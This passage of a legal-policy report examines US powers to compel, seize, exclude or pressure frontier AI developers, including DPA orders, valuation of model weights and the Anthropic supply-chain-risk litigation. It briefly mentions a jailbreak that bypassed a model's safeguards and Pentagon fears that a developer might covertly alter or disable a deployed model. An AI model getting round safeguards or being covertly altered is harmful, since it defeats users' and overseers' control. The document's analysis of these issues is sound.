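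In October 1950 the government used its new powers under the Defense Production Act to forbid the construction of buildings for amusement and recreation, to save scarce materials for defence work. Under the Commerce Department's current regulations, a directive can still require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using particular materials, services or facilities.

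A president could follow that example by halting a training run to free its chips for a defence project. The order would transfer use of the chips from the developer to the government, so it would fit the ordinary meaning of "allocate". It would be vulnerable to challenge if the chips then stood idle, because a court might conclude that the shortage was a pretext for stopping the training.

An order to withdraw a finished model because it helps criminals attack hospitals would be harder to justify. The government could argue that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that the power to allocate services "to such extent" as the president thinks necessary might include allocating none to the public. But the order would take the service away from the public without redirecting it to anyone on the government's side. It would also control general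 distribution in the civilian market, so the president might have to find that the model was scarce. That finding would seem odd, because the developer sells the service to millions of people and the government's complaint is that too many of them can use it.

The same problem affects an order to repair a model's safeguards. Under Title I, officials could have told Anthropic in June 2026 that it could keep distributing Fable 5 only if it repaired the safeguards. That would turn a power to allocate scarce goods into a power to set safety standards for products on general sale. The judges who rejected the use of a sanctions law to impose tariffs would probably be wary of that too. A government that wants a dangerous model off the market would do better to look for another statute, unless its real need is the model's computing power.

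### Voluntary agreements

Companies may be willing to help in an emergency but worry that cooperating with each other would break antitrust law. For instance, three developers that agreed to delay their next models could face a claim that they had conspired to restrict supply. Section 708 of the Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It also protects them if the agreed action makes them break a contract.

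The government must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. FEMA used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate their work. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the resulting agreement took effect in August.

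A similar agreement could let AI developers pool chips, share information about a jailbreak that works on several of their models, or delay a release while defenders patch their systems. Three months would be too long to wait in most incidents, so officials would need to prepare the agreement in advance. It would still bind only the developers that joined. If the most reckless developer stayed out, it might overtake those that had slowed down.

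### The Act's expiry in December 2026

The priority and allocation powers are among the parts of the Act due to expire on 11 December 2026. The current extension was part of a stopgap spending law that the House passed on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension clause, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), only changed the expiry date.

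Congress had not renewed the Defense Production Act again by 8 December, three days before the deadline. The annual defence authorisation bill is an obvious way to renew it, since last year's version extended the Act to September 2026. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had not yet become law. Neither had the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a new stopgap that would fund agencies until 19 March 2027. Extending government funding does not by itself extend the Defense Production Act, which has a separate expiry date.

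Congress has also considered narrowing Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes H.R. 7688, a bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April. The bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow the president to use the priority power only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under that rule, President Trump would have had to declare an emergency before Hegseth could carry out his threat. Trump could have done so, but would have had to explain publicly why a disagreement over contract terms amounted to an emergency. As of August, the bill had no Senate companion.

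An amendment to the defence bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have limited controls on the general distribution of a material to one year, among other changes, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. A developer would probably welcome the time limit, but an AI incident could end long before the controls expired.

If the Act lapses, the government will lose the power to issue new orders under Title I. The protection from lawsuits and the provision for voluntary agreements will survive, because Congress exempted both from the expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Act previously lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a period that included the whole air and ground war against Iraq. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that kept priority orders for the armed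 forces going under other laws, chiefly the Selective Service Act. A president could try the same thing if the Pentagon needed an AI model during a lapse, but this would help a civilian agency trying to get hospitals running again much less.

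## Taking possession of a developer's facilities, models or business

Several older laws let the president take over a company's plant if it refuses a military order, a power the Defense Production Act no longer contains. President Bush relied on these laws in 1991 to keep priority orders going without the Act. His order, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, cites the Military Selective Service Act, two army and air force provisions that Congress has since replaced with a single section, and a Navy law. Congress wrote these laws with factories in mind, and they fit an AI developer badly.

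### The seizure powers that remain

| Power | Trigger | Steps before the government takes possession | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | The president finds that national security requires prompt delivery of goods whose purchase Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme | Place an order citing the section. Above $25 million, first notify Congress and wait 60 days of session. The company then refuses or fails to fill the order | "Fair and just" rental |
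| Industrial mobilisation, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | War, or imminent war | Place an order. The company refuses to give it priority, make the goods or charge a reasonable price | "Fair and just" rental |
| Ordinary condemnation, 40 U.S.C. §§ 3113–3114 | An agency with authority to acquire real estate needs it for a public use | File a court case. To get title at once, also file a declaration of taking and deposit the estimated value | Just compensation, which a court decides if the parties disagree |
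| DPA, Title II (lapsed in 1953) | An immediate defence need that no other source could meet | Try all other means of getting the property on reasonable terms | Just compensation, with 75% of the government's figure up front if the owner disputed it |

The president can use the Selective Service provision in peacetime, without declaring an emergency. The provision, *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, also makes it a felony to wilfully refuse to prioritize an order, with a penalty of up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. But a civilian agency could not use this law to obtain a model.

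The $25 million threshold is low for AI. A $32.4 million order for a month's use of 15,000 chips would start the 60-day wait, which lengthens if Congress takes a long recess. During the wait, either house can veto the order. The Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and the government might argue that the waiting period is therefore invalid too. A court could just as easily strike down only the veto and keep the waiting period.

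The wartime power has no spending threshold or waiting period. Congress moved it from section 2538 of Title 10 to section 4882, effective January 2022, according to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*. The president can act through any department and could seize a plant on the day its owner refused an order. A dangerous jailbreak would not be enough by itself to trigger the power. However, the section does not define imminent war, and judges would probably hesitate to overrule a president on whether war was imminent during a confrontation with China.

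One law covers orders for "articles or materials" and the other covers orders for "products or materials". These terms suggest physical goods, and neither law mentions services, which the DPA expressly includes. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and excluded digital files sent over the internet. A developer would cite that case if the Pentagon ordered remote access to a model or a download of its weights. The Pentagon could respond by ordering servers with the model already installed, which are certainly articles. The developer would say that it does not make servers, but both laws also cover plants that can readily be converted to make what the government wants. The Pentagon's argument might succeed in wartime, but in peacetime a judge would be more likely to see it as an attempt to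 use a hardware law to obtain software.

The government could use ordinary condemnation to take a data centre's land and buildings if Congress had authorised and funded the purchase. It could not take the model weights this way, because the general condemnation statutes cover only real estate. Section 1498 of Title 28 lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and the owner can then sue for payment. That would help an agency that already had a copy of a model, but it does not require a developer to hand over weights it has kept secret.

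The DPA's lapsed requisition power would have fitted better. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* says it covered "materials, property, and facilities". *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) points out that Congress formally repealed the power in 2009. Because of that repeal, a president who took a developer's weights without a statute could not argue under *Youngstown* that Congress had merely let the power expire.

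### How two wartime seizures went

On 1 May 1943, during a coal strike, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, to take over the mines. Ickes left the managers in place as agents of the government, and the mines flew the American flag. The government kept the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay Pewee $2,241.26 for losses caused by a wage increase while it held the mine.

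In April 1944 the retailer Montgomery Ward defied a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract, and Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over its Chicago buildings. Soldiers carried the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government returned the buildings about two weeks later, after the workers voted for the union. The dispute continued, and in December Roosevelt sent the Army into Ward's properties in seven cities.

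In January 1945, a federal judge ruled that the second seizure of Montgomery Ward was illegal because the statute covered production, and Ward sold goods that other companies had made. The statute was an ancestor of today's Selective Service provision. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, and the Army left in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could settle the question. An AI developer could similarly argue that running a model does not count as producing articles, but the government might again return the property before the courts reach a final decision.

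In both disputes, the government mainly wanted work to continue on terms it had set, and the workers had reason to welcome the takeover. AI researchers who objected to a military order might instead side with their employer.

### What the government would get

How much officials would need to seize would depend on their goal. To shut a model down, they might need only the servers that run it. To keep it running, they would also need its weights, its software and some of the engineers. To build its successor, they would need most of the company.

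Occupying a building is less likely to secure the model weights than the developer's other assets, because the weights are easier to move. The developer may keep copies in several data centres, including some abroad, and its staff may hold the encryption keys. If executives expected a seizure, they might try to move the company overseas. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block this under IEEPA, because relocation would almost certainly involve transactions with foreigners. Such an order could freeze the company's funds and equipment as well as its weights.

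AI developers often use data centres that belong to other companies. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud and training partner, had invested $8 billion in the company by late 2024, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). To seize the computers that run Claude, officials might have to place their order with Amazon, and a building they occupied might also serve banks or hospitals. They could try to take only some of the servers. The old Navy law (reproduced on govinfo) expressly allows the president to take part of a factory, but only from a company equipped to make ships or war material. Asking Amazon to cooperate would usually be easier, and the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 in June suggests that a cloud company may sometimes be willing.

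No seizure law would transfer a lab's staff to the government. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, gives the most detailed account of the consequences. Much of what makes a lab successful is unwritten, including which experiments to trust and how to work out why a training run has failed. Senior researchers are often rich enough to leave, and they can join a rival because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, staff who disagree with the government first work more slowly. Then a few important people leave, managers are busy reorganising teams, and investors and customers lose confidence, until the company the government controls is no longer at the frontier.

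The scenario assumes that staff oppose the government, which is plausible if it wants to remove a model's safeguards, but during a cyberattack on hospitals many might work harder than usual. Officials might also need a seized model for only a few weeks. Jhallard expects a model taken from a lab to fall behind the best closed models within three months, but that is long enough to find and patch many software flaws. The loss of know-how is a much stronger argument against running a developer permanently than against using its model temporarily in an emergency.

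### Putting a price on the weights

Suppose the government takes a developer's newest weights and forbids the company to use them. The model cost $1 billion to train and earns $400 million a month in profit. The company is worth $380 billion, which Grogan notes was investors' valuation of Anthropic in February 2026. The developer's other figures are invented.

| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
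| Cost of a comparable open model | Reported training cost of China's DeepSeek-R1 | Under $6 million |
| Cost of training | The developer's own bill | $1 billion |
| Lost profit, government's estimate | 3 months × $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| Lost profit, developer's estimate | 10 months × $400 million | $4 billion |
| Share of company value | 10% of $380 billion | $38 billion |

The highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest. The government would have trouble defending the lowest, because DeepSeek's reported cost leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and a model from January 2025 is no substitute for a current one. The developer would have trouble defending the highest, because it is hard to say what share of a company's value belongs to one file, and the company's value may itself rest on shaky estimates. Grogan notes that Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at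 $60.6 billion using internal assumptions, with no market price to check them against.

That leaves lost profit, which depends on how soon a better model would have appeared. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) says frontier models "depreciate within months", which supports the government's case for paying less. The company would reply that the weights were also the starting point for its next product. If officials took only a copy and let the company keep selling access, the loss might be closer to an ordinary licence fee. But leading American developers rarely license their best weights, so there are few prices to compare it with.

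### Compelled contracts and public shares

A compelled contract avoids most of these problems. The government pays for a service at something like its normal price, and the company keeps its staff, its weights and the job of running the model. Officials might find this inadequate because the developer still controls the product and can be slow to deliver it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will increasingly treat developers like defence contractors, with private ownership, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. It argues that this suits the American system better than public ownership, but mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

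President Trump suggested another form of partial control on 5 June 2026, when he said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested a 5% stake for US sovereign funds (Moon, July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A stake that small would give the public some of the profits but would not let officials withdraw a model.

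Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own enough shares in the largest AI companies to exercise control over them. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax that these companies would pay in stock. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harmed the public. Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million and considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share both the wealth and the decisions.

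The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government stakes in AI companies, whether small or large. It argues that when a government owns part of an industry, its officials end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that taxes and general regulation could address the same concerns. Ownership could also make officials hesitate to order a shutdown during an incident. Sanders's office estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so a shutdown that cut AI share prices by a tenth would reduce the value of the public's holdings by $700 billion on paper.

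The legal basis for buying shares is uncertain even when a company agrees to sell. The Pentagon has bought stakes in several suppliers, including one worth $400 million in the rare-earth company MP Materials, but Press found no clear authority for this. The DPA allows purchases and subsidies but does not mention equity. In 2025 the White House asked Congress for explicit power to buy equity but did not get it. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would grant a limited version of that power. None of this would let the president force a company to issue shares during an emergency.

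### Nationalisation and a single government project

Some writers want the government to take over the companies completely. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls them a deeply dangerous enterprise that is becoming part of the security state, and proposes giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". The constitutional right to just compensation is an obstacle to paying so little. Schneier on Security more cautiously proposes that the government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Buying a failing company would be cheaper and legally simpler than seizing a healthy one, but officials could not choose the timing.

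A centralised project would bring the most advanced AI development under direct government control, which goes further than nationalising one company. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. One reason to centralise is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help. A single project could also stop development without the risk of a domestic competitor overtaking it.

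A centralised project would still be racing foreign rivals, and a mistake by its leaders would affect the country's whole effort. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement. The paper recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, and a way for staff to trigger an emergency pause. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the Manhattan Project had no private atomic bomb industry to absorb.

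Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might get a similar result without nationalising any company, by using the DPA to reserve so much computing power that no private company could train a frontier model. He acknowledges that lawyers dispute this. The Commerce Department would first have to rewrite its rule against taking a disproportionate share of a company's civilian market, and a court might still question whether a law about sharing scarce supplies allows the government to take nearly all of them.

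## Using government purchasing and informal pressure as leverage

Officials can influence a developer without seizing its property or giving it orders. The government is a large customer and can buy from others instead. It can also make an informal request, knowing that the company will consider the possible consequences of refusing. The Trump administration did both in 2026. Its attempt to exclude Anthropic from government work led to two lawsuits, and by late September each side had won one.

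### Two laws for excluding a supplier

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Barring a company from future contracts is more serious, and the usual procedure, debarment, gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Congress has created two special procedures for technology that might compromise the government's computers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, to worries in Congress in 2010 about attacks on the Pentagon through global supply chains. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

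| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
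| Notice to the company | The statute does not require advance notice | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". For an AI model, less intrusive measures might be testing each new version before installing it or letting the contract expire. Under section 3252, the defense secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work.

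In urgent cases, section 4713 lets an agency head "temporarily delay" notice to the company. This would make sense if, for example, an agency learned that a foreign spy at a developer was about to tamper with a model, since warning the company might also warn the spy. The agency must still give the company notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

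### The contract dispute and the two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production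 Act if it did not give way by 27 February.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as writing advertisements.

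Hegseth signed the determinations under both laws afterwards, on 3 March. They relied mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that this risk had grown because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

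Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. It needed two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under section 4713.

### The San Francisco rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. On 27 August, after the government produced its records, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

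Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. The company had argued publicly about limits on military AI, and both the social media posts and Michael's memorandum cited its public conduct as a reason for acting against it. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years and had never mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

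Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She cited an August decision by the D.C. Circuit, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, which it had listed as a "Chinese military company", notice and a chance to rebut the evidence. The government can skip this step in a real emergency, but Lin found no evidence of one. A hearing could also have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could shut Claude down mid-operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version first. By the summer the government had stopped relying on the shutdown claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version, a risk Lin thought applied to many other suppliers.

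Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks by hostile parties. Under that reading, a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary," however stubborn it may be. She also found that Hegseth did not explain his assertion that no milder measure would work, and that his letters to Congress left out the required discussion. Michael, the negotiator, wrote the risk assessment, which should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

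The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers argued that the social media post announcing the ban had no legal effect. Lin disagreed, so a company may be able to challenge such a post before any formal order follows. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his authority by telling agencies to stop using its products.

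Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides had asked the appeals court in California to pause that case until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In Washington, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. Three judges refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic challenged that too, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon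 Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

The same judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by section 4713. He cited the fact that Anthropic builds its own restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also said that a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

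The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then a fair opportunity to contest them. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that Hegseth was legally required to look for less intrusive measures and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

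On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

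### Why the two courts disagreed

The different statutes are part of the explanation, as AEI, a Washington think tank, noted after the early rulings. Lin could not uphold the designation without treating an American supplier as a potential "adversary". The D.C. Circuit only had to consider whether "any person" might manipulate the technology. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests arguably does that, whatever its motives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports this reading on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for the military even if it does not intend sabotage.

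That argument has force for an army that may depend on a model in combat. But the word "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, which suggests that Congress had similar conduct in mind. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to different threats. The majority's reading could also cover almost every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. It supported Anthropic in the case, but its members would have reason to worry whichever company had lost.

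The courts also considered different government actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings. Both went well beyond protecting military computers, so they looked more like punishment. The Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

Even so, the courts drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence. The government relied in part on a refusal involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. By her account, the dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive asked another supplier about the operation. The company took no action to stop it, and before the designation its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the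 Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

The wording of the statutes cannot explain the disagreement about due process. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the formal determination of 3 March until 19 March. Notice after sixteen days may count as prompt if the danger was urgent, but the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. The government could reply that it had to stop new installations immediately but needed time to replace existing ones. That would justify a short delay in notice if new installations were due that week. It is harder to see why Hegseth could not have set out the accusation at the 24 February meeting, when he was already threatening the designation.

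For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under section 4713, but Lin's ruling prevents it from relying on section 3252 or enforcing the wider ban on contractors.

### What exclusion can do in an incident

Exclusion can keep models that might contain a hidden flaw off military computers and out of contractors' work for the government. It can also put heavy financial pressure on a company that wants federal business. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

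But exclusion does not repair the model or stop a bank, a hospital or a criminal from using it. If the Pentagon had responded to the jailbreak of June 2026 only by excluding Fable 5, the public could have continued to use the model and the bypass. Removal is also slow. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for it, ten times as long as the export-control shutdown lasted. And a developer with no government customers, such as a foreign company that gives its weights away, would lose little from exclusion.

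Exclusion may also deprive the government of a supplier it needs. In April, weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. Lin took the government's continued interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur. But officials may have distrusted the company and still found its cybersecurity model too useful to give up. Either way, officials facing a large cyberattack would have reason to hesitate before excluding the developer of one of the best tools for finding software flaws.

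### Releases limited at the government's request

Officials who are worried about a new model can ask its developer to release it in stages, first to a few trusted organisations and later to everyone else. The early users can find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same tool. OpenAI appears to have agreed to this for GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, when only a small group of American companies had access. At about the same time, Anthropic's Mythos 5 became available again to a list of approved American institutions, but under an export-control order. The two restrictions would have looked much alike to customers, though OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, could legally have refused.

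Critics doubt that a developer is free to refuse. President Trump's June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline that same month. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, and Michael have since warned that companies that do not cooperate could face similar restrictions. A cautious company might conclude that it needs official approval for a release despite the order, and on this view the government has in effect created a licensing requirement without asking Congress.

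The administration answers that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that export controls are a separate power, which Commerce used against Anthropic after assessing the danger itself. The White House also pressed Meta to join the review programme, and no public order followed, which gives the administration's answer some support.

Calling the arrangement a licence overstates its legal effect. A licensing law would make it an offence to release a model without permission, whereas today a developer can release one and wait to see whether the government sends a letter. The difference matters most for a company that publishes its weights, because a letter sent after release would come too late to stop the weights from spreading.

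The critics are right about the pressure, though, and in some ways a developer would be better off under a formal licensing law. Such a law would normally set out what the developer must prove, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal. A company negotiating over an informal request has none of those protections, and its competitors cannot tell whether officials have treated everyone alike. The public is also less protected, because a developer willing to take the risk can ignore the request.

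### When persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court considered informal pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo urged those companies to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

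In NRA v. Vullo, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could continue its lawsuit. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten those others with government power to punish or suppress the group's speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. The Court did not find that Vullo had broken the law, because judges at that stage of a case only assume that the plaintiff's account is true.

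Hegseth's ban on contractors resembles the conduct the NRA alleged in *Vullo*, in which an official used her power over other companies to isolate an organisation whose views the government disliked. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. The precedent would fit even better if an official told Amazon to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power because of Amodei's essays on AI policy.

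*Vullo* is much less help to a developer when officials ask it to delay a dangerous model. Suppose an official tells OpenAI that a test has found a serious hacking ability and asks for two more weeks before general release. That is persuasion, even though the official's department has power over exports. If the official adds that a refusal will bring an export-control letter, the request becomes a threat. But *Vullo* forbids only threats aimed at speech, and this one is aimed at a hacking tool. To rely on the case, OpenAI would have to show that the official wanted to punish its opinions, or that releasing the model was protected speech. Otherwise, its better argument would be that export-control law does not authorise the letter.

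Even a company with a strong case under *Vullo* may not sue, because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. Compensation is also uncertain. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA could not recover damages from Vullo personally, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

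## Constitutional limits and how a company can contest an order

To contest an order, a developer needs legal grounds and a court that can act in time. Some grounds are available whichever statute officials use, because they come from the Constitution or from how courts interpret broad grants of power.

### The major questions doctrine

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Judges are especially wary when an agency finds a new power in an old law, or when Congress has considered granting the power and has not done so.

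A developer could make a substantial argument against the export-control letter of June 2026. Commerce had long said that remote use of software was not in itself an export, and the House had just passed a bill to extend export controls to it. The government would answer that a letter to one company about two models matters far less than regulation of the national power supply. But courts consider how much power an agency claims, and treating a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export would mean that a foreigner's use of almost any American online software is also an export.

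The doctrine matters less when Congress has plainly authorised compulsion. Rozenshtein makes this point about the DPA, which exists to direct industry, but adds that a demand is harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies with full force in national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 opinion that it should not, because Congress usually intends to give presidents wide discretion in that field. When the Court struck down President Trump's tariffs in 2026, three justices refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, three dissenters would have made one, and the other three rejected the tariffs without using the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts also stressed that the power to tax belongs to Congress, so the government could still argue that a ban on dangerous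 exports is different. That argument would be little help to an official who used the Defense Production Act to withdraw a model from American customers.

### Is a model speech?

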